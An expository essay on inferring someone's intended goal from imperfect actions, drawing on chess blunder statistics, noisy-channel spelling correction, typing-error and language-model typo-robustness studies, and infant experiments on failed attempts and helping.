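Under the Elo formula, the lower-rated player's expected score is 36% for a gap of 100 points and 1/11, or about 9%, for a gap of 400. If we ignore draws for now, a player who wants to win loses to an opponent rated 400 points higher in 10 games out of 11. A player who wants to lose can do so every time, by resigning if necessary. A loss is therefore only 1.1 times as likely if the player wanted to lose, so it provides log₂ 1.1, or about 0.14 bits, of evidence for that goal. Ten losses in a row provide 1.4 bits, or odds of less than 3 to 1. Since hardly anyone plays chess hoping to lose, the observer should still believe that the player was trying to win.

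Draws change the figure a little. If the weaker player's 9% score came entirely from draws, he would draw 18% of the games and lose the rest, and each loss would carry 0.29 bits of information. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, note that weaker players score a few percentage points more than the formula predicts, perhaps because ratings are uncertain. That makes each loss slightly more informative.

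A win is much stronger evidence of a player's goal than a loss. Anyone can lose on purpose, so Lee Sedol's one win against AlphaGo is hard to reconcile with a wish to lose. His four losses are consistent with wanting to win or wanting to lose. But many players never beat a much stronger opponent, so an observer has to infer their goal from their moves.

### Endgames with known answers

The observer can use the moves as evidence only if they know which ones were mistakes. Chess engines, the programs that analyse positions, are far stronger than any human player, but they can't identify mistakes with certainty. An engine may rate one move higher than another when both lead to the same result.

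Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, avoided this difficulty by studying only endgames with at most six pieces on the board. Computers have solved these completely by working backwards from finished positions and recording whether best play by both sides leads from each position to a win, a draw or a loss. The resulting table is called a tablebase. Anderson and colleagues defined a blunder as a move that turns the player's won position into a drawn or lost one, or a drawn position into a lost one.

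They took their positions from about 200 million games on an internet chess server for amateurs and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They excluded positions that were already lost, because no move there could make the result worse. That left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players. For the amateurs, they focused on games in which each side had three minutes for all its moves.

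The definition considers only whether a move worsens the theoretical result. If two moves both keep the draw, neither is a blunder, even if only one of them sets the opponent a hard problem. A player in a drawn position might also risk a theoretically losing move because he expects the opponent to miss the refutation. The tablebase would label this a blunder even if it was a sensible gamble.

Anderson and colleagues measured how hard each decision was by the share of legal moves that were blunders, which they called the position's blunder potential. This is the chance that a player choosing a legal move at random would blunder. If 18 of a position's 20 legal moves are blunders, its blunder potential is 0.9.

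Both groups of players did much better than random choice, and a simple formula roughly fits how often they went wrong. Suppose that a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move (one that isn't a blunder) as any given blunder. Writing β for the blunder potential, the chance of a blunder is

β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best-fitting value of c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. When half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of one in 16 for amateurs and one in 101 for top players. The formula is a Boltzmann model with only two values, one for every sound move and a lower one for every blunder. It is crude, since turning a win into a draw counts the same as turning it into a loss.

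Difficulty mattered more than skill. Among amateurs rated between 1200 and 1800, even the weakest blundered less often at any given blunder potential than the strongest did at a blunder potential 0.2 higher. That is a large difference in skill, since a player rated 600 points above an opponent has an expected score of 97%. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

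The difficulty of the position also mattered more than the time left. Players rated between 1500 and 1599 blundered less with about ten seconds left than with over a minute left in positions whose blunder potential was 0.2 higher. Anderson and colleagues compare this with the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character and overlook their situation. An observer who sees a blunder in a difficult position and infers that the player wanted to lose makes this kind of mistake.

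### Weighing the moves

The factor of 15 allows an observer to turn a player's moves into bits of evidence. The observer needs a rival goal to compare with winning, and the simplest is its mirror image: a player who wants to lose, and who is as good at finding blunders as an ordinary amateur is at avoiding them. Such a player is 15 times as likely to choose any given blunder as any given sound move. (Someone who wanted to lose and also to hide it would play differently.)

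In positions where half the legal moves are blunders, a player who wants to win makes a sound move 15 times out of 16, and a mirror-image player who wants to lose does so only once in 16. A sound move is therefore 15 times as likely from a player who wants to win, so it gives log₂ 15, or about 3.9, bits of evidence that she does. Each blunder gives 3.9 bits of evidence that she wants to lose.

If she makes 27 sound moves and 3 blunders, each blunder cancels one sound move, leaving 24. Those 24 moves give about 94 bits of evidence, or odds of more than 10²⁸ to 1, that she wants to win. She may still have lost all of these games, because a single blunder can turn a draw into a loss and a competent opponent will not let her recover the draw.

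The thirty decisions would normally come from several games, because a player in a lost position can't blunder again. The sum also treats the decisions as independent. If all three blunders came from one misunderstanding about rook endings, they would be weaker evidence than three unrelated blunders, and the same applies to sound moves that repeat a memorised technique. Even if correcting for this left only a quarter of the 94 bits, little doubt would remain.

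### Errors on hard and easy decisions

Blunders and other moves have equal weight only when half the legal moves are blunders. The table keeps the factor of 15 and gives the figures for an easier and a harder position.

| Legal moves that are blunders | Blunder rate if she wants to win | Blunder rate if she wants to lose | Evidence from a sound move | Evidence from a blunder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
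| 10% | 0.7% | 62.5% | 1.4 bits for winning | 6.4 bits for losing |
| 50% | 6.25% | 93.75% | 3.9 bits for winning | 3.9 bits for losing |
| 90% | 37.5% | 99.3% | 6.4 bits for winning | 1.4 bits for losing |

When 90% of the available moves are blunders, a player who wants to win still blunders more than a third of the time, and a player who wants to lose almost always blunders. A blunder is therefore less than three times as likely from a player who wants to lose, so it is only 1.4 bits of evidence against the hypothesis that the player wants to win. A sound move is 6.4 bits of evidence for that hypothesis, because a player looking for a blunder is very unlikely to choose a sound move. When only 10% of the moves are blunders, a player who wants to win almost always avoids them. A blunder is then 6.4 bits of evidence against the hypothesis, and a sound move is only 1.4 bits for it.

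In general, a sound move gives log₂ c + r bits in favour of winning, and a blunder gives −log₂ c + r, where

r = log₂ [ (1 − β + cβ) / (c(1 − β) + β) ]

The term r is zero when half the available moves are blunders, 2.5 bits when 90% are, and −2.5 bits when 10% are. In the 90% positions, the total therefore favours the goal of winning until she has blundered in 82% of them. In the 10% positions, it favours the goal of losing once she has blundered in more than 18%. The dividing line in chess thus depends on how difficult the decision is, whereas it was half of the disputed choices when the observer inferred a goal from books sorted into two boxes.

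An observer therefore learns little about the goal from errors on hard decisions, but a lot from successes on them. Suppose that a typical amateur faces 30 positions in which 90% of the moves are blunders, and blunders in 11 of them. The 19 sound moves add about 122 bits of evidence that he is trying to win, and the blunders subtract about 15, leaving 106. That is more than the 94 bits from the record with only three blunders, where the decisions were easier.

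### A player who doesn't care

Wanting to lose is an extreme alternative to wanting to win. A player might instead be indifferent to the result, like a bored child who picks legal moves at random. Indifference is harder to rule out than a desire to lose, because random moves are often sound.

When half the available moves are blunders, the indifferent player makes a sound move half the time and the player who wants to win makes one 15 times out of 16. A sound move is therefore less than twice as likely from the player who wants to win, and adds only 0.9 bits of evidence for that goal. A blunder is eight times as likely from the indifferent player and subtracts 3 bits. The 27 sound moves and 3 blunders give 24.5 − 9, or about 15.5 bits in favour of wanting to win. Odds of roughly 46,000 to 1 are still strong evidence, but the total is nearly 80 bits below the earlier 94.

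Easy positions provide little evidence against the hypothesis that a player is indifferent and moves at random. If 10% of the available moves are blunders, a random mover avoids them nine times out of ten, so a sound move provides only 0.14 bits of evidence against indifference, the same as one loss to an opponent rated 400 points higher. If 90% are blunders, a sound move provides 2.6 bits against indifference, while a blunder provides only 1.3 bits for it. In such positions, the amateur's 19 sound moves and 11 blunders together provide 36 bits of evidence against indifference.

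An observer who always used the factor of 15 would misjudge beginners. If a beginner makes 23 sound moves and 7 blunders in positions where half the moves are blunders, the same arithmetic makes her about as likely to be indifferent as to want to win. This is only because the observer has assumed that anyone who wants to win is as skilled as an average player on the server. Random moves would do as well as hers only about once in 380 attempts. If the observer lets the factor vary, a value of a little over 3 fits her record best, and the evidence then favours wanting to win by 6.5 bits, although choosing the factor after seeing the record makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is. An observer inferring someone's goal therefore has to estimate their skill as well, and the same moves provide evidence about both.

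### Whether chess errors are random

Chess errors are less random than the slips in the sorting example, where nobody could have predicted which books the woman would misplace.

Anderson and colleagues tested how well a program could predict blunders. Half the decisions they gave it were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 73% of the time using blunder potential alone, and 75% with other measures of difficulty added. It was right only 55% of the time using the two players' ratings and 53% using the time remaining, and neither improved its predictions once it had the measures of difficulty. The researchers also showed 720 people pairs of positions and asked in which one the player had blundered. The participants were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the program.

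Later programs predict the move itself. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which predicts a person's next move from the position, the moves that led to it and the players' ratings. It was right in 57.1% of 884,049 positions from fast online games. A random guess among 20 legal moves would be right 5% of the time. The test excluded the first ten moves of each game, which are easy to memorise, and all moves after a player's clock first fell below 30 seconds, because moves under time pressure are noisier.

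The program could reach a success rate of 57.1% without predicting errors, since most moves are not errors and good moves are often easy to guess. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) describes a smaller model that also uses the time on the clock. Its first guess matched the player's move 55.23% of the time, and the move was among its first five guesses 90.95% of the time. But it systematically underpredicted blunders. Kumar S attributes this to training it to name the most common move, which is rarely a blunder. The model was also least accurate for the weakest players, at 49.48% for those rated below 1100 compared with 57.38% for those rated between 1900 and 1999.

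This doesn't prove that blunders are random either. Suppose a player in a certain position makes a sound move 40% of the time, a particular blunder 35% of the time, and other moves the rest of the time. A perfect model of him would always rank the sound move first, so its top prediction would miss every blunder, even though it gave the blunder the right probability.

*Playing Dumb* (2026) examines Maia-2, an earlier program in the same series. The paper collects more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder as the most likely move for the weakest players but the engine's best move for stronger ones. A blunder here is a move that lowers the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. Maia-2 matches only about half of people's moves, so its predictions don't show how often weak players really made those blunders. They do suggest that many blunders are typical of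 a level of skill.

Even positions that an engine rates as equal can be harder for one side. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, studied 1,661 opening positions that the engine Stockfish rated almost exactly equal. After allowing for the players' ratings, some of these positions favoured White in practice and others favoured Black, typically by about two percentage points. Park measured the imbalances separately in two non-overlapping groups of accounts, and the results from one group predicted those from the other. The players on the disfavoured side also thought for longer. The positions may not be the cause, because players choose their openings, and those who choose a particular line may be unusually good at it. But if errors were unrelated to both the position and the players who reach it, the imbalances would not have recurred across the two groups.

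Surprisingly, stronger players do not always blunder less. Some endgame positions occurred thousands of times on the amateur server, so Anderson and colleagues could compare how players of different ratings handled the same decision. In several of these common positions, skill made almost no difference, and in several others the stronger players blundered more often than the weaker ones. In each example the player had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so there was nothing to gain by giving the win away.

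### Predictable errors and rival goals

Chess errors have some structure, since anyone who knows which positions are hard can describe a player's blunders more briefly than by listing them. When mistakes are structured, the inference can favour a contrived goal over the true one, so chess errors might seem to pose a problem for it.

But an observer who takes difficulty into account should expect this pattern. Suppose a player faces 300 decisions, 100 at each of the three levels of difficulty in the table, and blunders 45 times. Suppose also that a vast number of other players choose legal moves at random in the same positions, and we keep only the few who blunder at most 45 times. A typical player in this group will make about 1 blunder in the easy positions, 6 in the middle group and 38 in the hard ones, because a larger share of the legal moves are blunders in harder positions.

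The formula gives the same numbers for an amateur with a factor of 15. The agreement is exact in the limit of many decisions. Among random players whose total number of blunders is capped, the blunder rate at each difficulty follows the same formula, and the cap determines c. An agency score for winning that compares the player with random legal moves therefore already allows for blunders to cluster on hard decisions, so adding the cluster to a contrived goal does not improve that goal's score.

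Other patterns are more specific, such as the endgames in which stronger players do worse. Stronger players may have learned a rule of thumb that works in most positions but fails in these. A limit on how many moves ahead people look would explain other regular errors. Neither explanation involves a goal other than winning. An observer who used a different goal to explain the endgame errors would have to suppose that stronger players prefer a draw to a win in just these positions. Since the same players try to win elsewhere, the observer would have to add a separate exception to the goal for each position.

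An error is predictable if something about the position or the player makes it more likely, but another goal explains it only if that goal is short to state and also fits the player's other choices. Maia-3 can predict many human moves, but its 79 million parameters are a description of how people play, and that description is far too long to count as a simple goal.

Sometimes a different goal could plausibly explain a player's apparent errors. Regan and colleagues analysed more than 700,000 tournament moves and found that people make larger errors when either side is well ahead than when the game is level. One explanation is that players perceive differences in value proportionally, like shoppers who would cross town to save five dollars on a cheap item but not on an expensive one. Another is that they are taking sensible risks, because they want the point for winning, and a slightly worse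 position changes the expected score very little when the game is already lopsided. If so, some moves that an engine counts as errors would not be mistakes by the player's own standard.

The two explanations make different predictions about players whose opponents are rated 150 points higher. Such a player needs to be about a pawn ahead on Stockfish's scale to have even chances. If people took more risks when an error would hurt their chances less, he should be most careful when he is about a pawn ahead. Regan and colleagues found that players made the smallest errors when the position was level, whether the opponent was stronger or weaker. They regard this as only a partial test, but it is evidence against the idea that the extra errors serve the player's goal.

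An observer can still infer the wrong goal if a player's errors are regular enough. Suppose a player often overlooks backward knight moves, and in certain positions such a move is the only sound one out of ten. A rival goal, "win, but without moving a knight backwards", fits those blunders better than the goal of winning. He would blunder in such a position 37.5% of the time if he wanted to win and 99.3% of the time under the rival goal, so each blunder adds 1.4 bits of evidence for the rival. If the extra condition takes 20 bits to state, the rival becomes more probable than the true goal after 15 such blunders in a row. But each time he finds the knight move, the true goal gains 6.4 bits, which cancels more than four blunders.

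## Typing errors

A typist's goal is to type the next word, so it changes every second or two, while a chess player has one goal for the whole game. A reader has to infer the intended word from the typist's behaviour, which is the keystrokes. People do this so easily that they often read past a typo without noticing it. Engineers had to write the inference down to make computers do it, which makes its steps easy to examine.

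### The noisy channel

The standard method treats a misspelling as a correct word that picked up noise on its way to the page. Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories and at IBM applied this idea to spelling at about the same time. The Bell Laboratories version appeared in Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990), *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model*. Its main assumption, as Church and Gale (1991) put it in *Probability scoring for spelling correction*, is that typists know which words they want and the noise comes in between them and the keyboard. If x is the string on the page and w is a word that the typist may have wanted, then

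P(w | x) ∝ P(w) × P(x | w)

The first factor on the right is how common the word w is. The second is how likely someone who wanted w is to type x. In Brill and Moore's example, a person who wants "the" will quite often type "teh" and almost never "hippopotamus".

Kernighan and colleagues' best-known example is the string "acress", which is a single slip away from six English words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, work through it using the slip probabilities from 1990 and word counts from a modern collection of 404 million words.

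| Intended word | Slip | Chance of the slip, per million | Uses per million words | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| across | e typed for o | 9.3 | 299 | 2,781 | 36.5% |
| actress | t left out | 117 | 23.1 | 2,703 | 35.5% |
| acres | extra s (two ways) | 66.3 | 31.8 | 2,108 | 27.7% |
| access | r typed for c | 0.2 | 91.6 | 19 | 0.3% |
| caress | c and a swapped | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 0.04% |
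| cress | extra a | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.01% |

Someone who types "acress" may have meant "across" or "actress". "Across" is 13 times as common, which favours it by 3.7 bits. But typists leave out a t after a c nearly 13 times as often as they type e instead of o, which cancels almost all of that evidence and leaves "across" ahead by 0.04 bits.

"Across" is the wrong correction, because the writer was describing a "stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour" had defined her. Jurafsky and Martin replace the plain word frequencies with the chance of each word appearing between "versatile" and "whose", estimated from pairs of neighbouring words. This context alone makes "actress" about 170 times as likely as "across", and taking the spelling into account raises that to about 2,100 times. The two words are equally likely after "versatile", so the 170-fold lead comes entirely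 from "whose", which follows "actress" far more often than it follows "across".

Human readers need context too. When Church and Gale asked judges to assess their program's corrections, the judges were very reluctant to choose until they could see a line or two of surrounding text. But most typos are easier to correct than "acress". The program gave "lawyer" practically 100% for "laywer", and for "progession" it gave "progression" 94%, "procession" 4% and "profession" 2%.

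The typist might also have had the contrived goal of writing "acress". Spelling out six arbitrary letters takes 28.2 bits. By the probabilities in the table, naming "actress" and then the slip takes 28.5 bits, so the two explanations are nearly equal in length before accounting for how seldom people want a string that is in no dictionary. If they want one once in every thousand words, the contrived goal takes another 10 bits, which makes "actress" with a slip the better explanation.

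### What typing slips look like

Damerau (1964), in *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors*, assumed that a misspelt word contains at most one error: a wrong letter, a missing letter, an extra letter or a swap of two neighbouring letters. In a test on garbled text, his program correctly identified over 95% of errors of these four kinds. The assumption keeps the search small. At most 343 other strings are one such error away from a six-letter string, and even for "acress", which Church and Gale call unusually difficult, only six of them were candidate corrections.

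The largest study of ordinary typing is *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018). Its 168,960 volunteers, almost all using desktop or laptop keyboards, each copied 15 English sentences and left errors in 1.17% of the characters. They came from a typing-test website, and nearly three quarters had taken a typing course, so the general public may do worse. In a similar study of 37,370 people on phones, *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019), the rate of uncorrected errors was 2.3%.

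Dhakal and colleagues analysed 783 of their typists to separate the kinds of error, counting errors the typists later fixed. In *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gathered comparable figures from earlier experiments in which people typed on touchscreens and could not correct anything.

| Typists | Wrong letter | Missing letter | Extra letter | Swapped letters |
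|---|---|---|---|---|
| 783 volunteers, physical keyboards | 1.65% | 0.80% | 0.67% | not counted |
| 8 young adults, touchscreen | 3.47% | 0.17% | 0.25% | 0.07% |
| 8 people with Parkinson's disease, touchscreen | 12.38% | 1.13% | 6.63% | 0.69% |
| 15 people aged 67 to 89, touchscreen | 5.80% | 10.80% | 4.60% | 0.00% |

Wrong letters are the most common error in every group except the oldest, and they often come from hitting a key next to the right one. Swaps such as "teh" are rare, and the young adults hit a wrong key about fifty times as often as they swapped two letters. The groups are small, but the differences between them are large and have plausible causes. Tremor can make a finger touch the screen twice, and researchers attribute most of the older typists' missing letters to memory and attention.

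Shi and colleagues built these causes into a simulated typist. Its finger lands less accurately when it moves faster, it sometimes forgets to press a key, and it can mistake a typo for correct text. With suitable settings, it came close to the young adults on all four kinds of error. It produced far too few extra letters for the other two groups: 2.75% instead of 6.63% for the people with Parkinson's disease, and 0.48% instead of 4.60% for the older adults. It therefore probably lacks some of the causes of their errors.

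A person who writes "fisikle" for "physical" may have pressed exactly the keys she meant to, so not every misspelling is a slip. The word she intended is still clear even though the letters she intended were wrong, and a program can find it if it allows for people writing f for ph. Brill and Moore's version of the noisy channel learns such replacements of whole groups of letters.

### Why the pattern rarely misleads

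When people mistype, they often hit a key next to the one they meant. Identifying one of the five or so neighbouring keys takes 2.3 bits, while identifying one of the other 25 letters takes 4.6, so a list of someone's typos is shorter if it uses the keyboard layout. Such structure can favour a contrived goal, but it mostly doesn't here. The layout helps predict which wrong key the typist will hit, but the list must still include the position of each typo. A reader who expects neighbouring keys also gets the same saving without attributing a different goal to the typist, much as an observer of chess can expect blunders in hard positions.

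In typing, the rival goals are the other words the person might have meant. A word is a serious rival if it is common and fits the sentence, and keyboard layout has little to do with either. Someone who aims for "kitchen" but hits a neighbouring key for one letter can produce about 35 strings, none of which is an English word. The result looks like a mistake and still has six of the seven intended letters.

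Knowing which slips are common helps a reader work out the intended word. If every slip were equally likely, "across" would have beaten "actress" by 13 to 1 on frequency alone. Taking into account that people tend to drop a t after a c brought "actress" level. Kernighan and colleagues' program learned such tendencies without a record of what anyone had meant to type. It first corrected a large set of typos by treating all slips as equally likely. It then counted the slips that its corrections implied, used the counts to correct the typos again, and repeated the process. The same keystrokes can therefore reveal both the words people intended and the slips they tend to make.

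Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, compared structured and unstructured slips by putting typos into test questions for five language models. Replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, and replacing the same number with random letters lowered it by 3.6. Hu and colleagues conjecture that this small difference arises because the usual keyboard layout keeps apart letters that often occur together, so a neighbouring key less often produces something that looks like another word.

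Errors that follow the language are harder to catch because the text still reads smoothly. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) examines programs that read text from images. When programs built on language models misread a letter in English handwriting, the result was another real word 57% of the time, compared with 14% for random changes of the same size. Older recognition programs stayed close to the chance rate.

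Software can turn keyboard slips into errors of this more dangerous kind. Autocorrect replaces a string with a likely word, and if it picks the wrong one, the evidence of the slip disappears. In Japanese, people usually type sounds in Roman letters and a program converts them into characters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) gives the example of a typist who wants "noseru" (to place something on something) but hits t instead of r. The program converts "nosetu" into characters that mean "phrase". Even correct typing can produce the wrong word, because "sanka" may be converted to the characters for "participation" or "oxidation".

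### Slips that make another word

Ordinary slips sometimes produce real words as well. Jurafsky and Martin cite estimates that between 25% and 40% of spelling errors are valid English words, as in "leaving in about fifteen minuets". Some of these come from confusing words that sound alike, such as "piece" and "peace". Others happen because many short words differ by only one letter, so one wrong key can turn "for" into "fir" or "foe".

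The majority rule that applied to the sorted books usually identifies a long word despite a slip, because most of the letters that distinguish it from another word are still correct. But "from" and "form" differ in only two places, so swapping the middle letters turns one into the other, and the letters alone no longer show which word the typist wanted.

The words around a typed word can reveal a slip. Suppose that people who want "from" type "form" once in 10,000 times. Seeing "form" then gives a reader 13.3 bits of evidence against a slip. In "a letter form my sister", suppose that the context makes "from" a million times as likely as "form". That gives 19.9 bits for "from", leaving 6.6 bits, or odds of 100 to 1, that the typist wanted "from". In "fill in the form", the context also favours "form", so the reader has no reason to suspect a slip. In general, a slip is the more likely explanation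 only when the odds the context gives for the other word are greater than the odds against the slip.

Jurafsky and Martin work through an example with real counts. "Thew" is a rare word for muscular strength, but someone typing "the" can also produce it by hitting an extra key. After "two of", "the" is nearly five million times as likely as "thew", and the chance of mistyping "the" as "thew" is 7 in a million. If typists get one word in 20 wrong, the odds are 35 to 1 that someone who typed "thew" there meant "the".

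That result depends on how careful the typist is. The newswire stories that Church and Gale used had about 500 typos per million words, a hundredth of the assumed rate. If the chance of typing "thew" for "the" fell in proportion, the odds would shift to 3 to 1 in favour of "thew". An odd word is more likely to be deliberate if the writer is careful. Programs that ignore this tend to overcorrect, replacing unusual names with common words. To avoid this, many programs change a word only if the alternative is much better.

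### Corrections

Someone who watches the keystrokes has more evidence than someone who reads only the finished text, because typists go back and fix mistakes. In Dhakal and colleagues' study, 6.3% of all keypresses were backspace or delete, or 2.3 per sentence. A correction shows that an earlier action was unintended, and an observer of a lost chess game usually lacks this kind of evidence.

Suppose a typist writes "form", presses backspace three times and types "rom". She deleted the m only to reach the two misplaced letters before it. The observer finds the slip by comparing what she deleted with what she typed instead. The comparison also helps distinguish slips from changes of mind. If she replaces "form" with "from", she was probably fixing a slip, because the words differ by one swap, whereas if she replaces "big" with "enormous", she probably thought of a better word.

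Timing can also help reveal typing errors, even when the typist doesn't correct them. In the experiment in *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), participants could not correct anything, and 3.9% of their keystrokes were wrong. The average interval between keys was 50 milliseconds for correct characters and 114 milliseconds for incorrect ones. The delay probably reflects hesitation or the typist's own monitoring.

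A typist who leaves a word alone also provides evidence, and its strength depends on her habits. Shi and colleagues report figures for 30 Finnish typists in a laboratory, whose instructions were to leave no errors in the text. They fixed about 94% of their wrong keystrokes. If one of them leaves "form" in place, that is about 4.1 bits of evidence that she meant it, because she would have let a slip stand only once in 18 times. In 5,140 samples from volunteers typing on their phones, the share of wrong keystrokes that they fixed was only about 59%, and the same inaction is worth 1.3 bits. (Both figures are too high for anyone who tends to overlook typos that happen to be real words.)

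The phone typists may simply have cared less. Shi and colleagues' simulated typist tries to maximise

(1 − Err^α) − w·t

where Err is the share of errors in the text, t is the time taken, and α and w set how much each matters. A large w produces a typist who leaves mistakes because fixing them takes too long. A typo that stays in a hurried message is therefore evidence of how much the sender values her time, and it hardly affects the inference about which word she wanted.

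People can also correct the observer. If a phone changes an unusual surname into a common noun and the owner changes it back, she has shown that the odd spelling was intentional. Many programs then add the word to their dictionary and stop treating it as a probable error.

### How well language models recover the intended text

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KeySense*, directly measured how well intended words can be recovered. Their system lets people rest all ten fingers on a tablet's screen, which produces many stray touches. A small language model then guesses each word from the noisy letters. On an artificial test set, its first guess was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 75.7% and 79.3% for two statistical methods. The model received one word at a time, without the kind of context that resolved "acress".

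Most other recent tests are indirect. Researchers add typos to a question and check whether a model still answers it correctly. When Hu and colleagues varied the number of typos for two of their models, accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of the words contained a typo, far more than in most people's finished text. Above that rate, accuracy fell steeply, and on one set of arithmetic problems it dropped by 30 to 40 points when every word had a typo.

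The arrangement of the errors mattered as much as their number. Three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as one error in each of 50%, although the totals are similar. A word with one wrong letter is still recognisable, and the surrounding words help, but a word with three may be impossible to identify. Errors that kept all the original letters were much less harmful. With 15.7% of the characters changed, replacing letters caused a drop of 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them caused a drop of 2.4.

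Mibayashi and Ohshima found the same contrast between lost and recoverable information in Japanese, where one wrong key can change the whole word. They tested eleven models on 384 questions. Swapping or replacing keystrokes consistently lowered accuracy, while substituting homophones had little effect. The models may have used context to identify the intended words, though the test drew its homophones from a short fixed list and changed few words.

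Larger models generally handle typos better. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), they kept more of their accuracy as typos accumulated. But *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), which covers 18 models, reports noticeable losses for small and large ones alike. All of these are open models, much weaker than the strongest now in use, and Hu and colleagues warn against applying their figures to leading assistants. Among the older systems reviewed in *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), GPT-4 was already almost as resilient to misspellings as humans.

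Reasoning before answering can also reduce the harm from typos. Hu and colleagues gave one model 164 arithmetic problems, both with and without this reasoning. Without it, replacing letters with random ones lowered the model's score by 7.3 points, and replacing them with letters from neighbouring keys lowered it by 6.8. With reasoning, the first loss disappeared and the second shrank to 1.8. The typos were the same in both conditions, so much of the loss came from how little time the model had spent working out the intended question, rather than from missing evidence about it.

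## Plans that fail in hard environments

Unlike a mistyped word, which usually still contains most of the intended letters, a plan can fail so completely that it achieves nothing the person wanted. An observer then has to infer the goal from the attempt alone. Infants seem able to do this before they can say much.

### Infants and failed attempts

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty 18-month-olds with five objects that his laboratory had built, so that no infant could have seen them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard enough, and another was a cylinder with a string of beads that fitted inside it. Ten infants watched an adult succeed with each object, for example by pulling the dumbbell apart or lowering the beads into the cylinder. Ten others watched him try three times with each object and fail, because his hand slipped off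 the dumbbell or the beads fell just outside the cylinder. He said nothing about failing and kept a neutral face. Each infant then had 20 seconds with the object.

Infants who had seen the adult only fail at the act completed it in 80% of trials, compared with 76% for infants who had seen the adult succeed. The rate was 24% for infants who had seen no demonstration and 20% for those who had watched the adult handle the objects in some other way.

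The adult's misses were scattered. When he tried to press a button with a stick, he landed to the left of it, then to the right, then too high. Someone who wanted to avoid the button would also have missed three times, but would have had no reason to keep coming so close. (The adult was acting, as Meltzoff notes, so his real goal was to look as if he were trying. The infants could hardly have guessed that.)

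In another experiment, 30 infants saw a person's hands slip off the dumbbell and 30 saw mechanical pincers make the same movements. Of those who had watched the person, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the pincers. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds use goals to explain what people do, but not what objects do.

Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, suspected that the infants had learned what the objects could do, rather than what the adult wanted. An infant who sees beads dangling over the rim of a cylinder might think of putting them in, whatever the person holding them intends. Huang and colleagues repeated Meltzoff's procedure and added two conditions. Some infants saw each object before and after the act, while a screen hid the act itself. Others saw the adult hold the parts about a centimetre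 apart for ten seconds and then put them back.

| What the infants saw | Meltzoff, 18 months | Huang and colleagues, 19 months | Huang and colleagues, 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complete act | 76% | 76% | 70% |
| Three failed attempts | 80% | 54% | 44% |
| Only the objects before and after | not tested | 48% | 39% |
| The parts held close together | not tested | not tested | 48% |
| Other handling of the objects | 20% | 25% | not tested |

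The infants learned about as much from the objects alone as from failed attempts. In the older group, the infants' first action was the intended one in 32% of trials after failed attempts and 60% after the complete act, so some of them probably found the intended action by exploring.

With ten infants in each group, a modest difference could have gone undetected. Learning about objects also doesn't easily explain the result with the machine, because its pincers pulled at the dumbbell much as the hands did. The basic finding has held up better than Meltzoff's explanation. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Bellagamba and Tomasello in which 18-month-olds completed 72% of the acts they had seen fail, though 12-month-olds rarely did.

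### Infants who help

A stronger test keeps the objects in the same state and varies what the adult wants. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, gave 24 infants aged 18 months ten tasks of this kind. In one, an adult either dropped a marker and tried unsuccessfully to reach it or deliberately threw it on the floor. The marker ended up on the floor both times, but the adult wanted it back only when he had dropped it. In another, he bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet while trying to put magazines either inside it or on top of it.

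Each infant saw five tasks in which the adult had a problem and five in which he didn't. In six of the ten tasks, infants did the helpful thing significantly more often when he had a problem, and 22 of the 24 infants helped at least once. In 84% of cases they helped within ten seconds, before the adult had looked at them or said anything.

Infants who don't help may still have understood the goal. *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping* (Bridgers and Gweon, 2018) discusses a task in which an adult tried to sit on a chair with a bottle on it. His goal was obvious, yet the infants rarely moved the bottle. They had never practised clearing the chair, whereas before a separate task involving a cabinet, they had been able to open its doors. Bridgers and Gweon suggest that the infants knew what the adult wanted but were unsure how to help.

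Other researchers have replicated the task with the out-of-reach object. A review, *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, reports that infants in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru help in this way, though not equally often. Results for younger infants, on a different measure, are less impressive. An earlier study reported that 11-month-olds expect a hand to reach for the same object as before, even after it has swapped places with another. When several laboratories repeated the study for *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019), the infants looked ahead along the hand's old path rather than towards its old goal.

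### What caused the failure

To learn from a failure, an observer has to judge what caused it. In *16-month-olds rationally infer causes of failed actions*, Gweon and Schulz (2011) studied how 83 infants judge the cause of their own failures. An experimenter pressed a button on a green toy and it played music. She then gave the infant a toy that never worked, and left a red one within reach on a cloth. When the infant's toy was the same green one, 64% of infants first handed it to a parent, as if they suspected they were doing something wrong. When the infant's toy was yellow, only 21% did so, and the rest went for the red toy.

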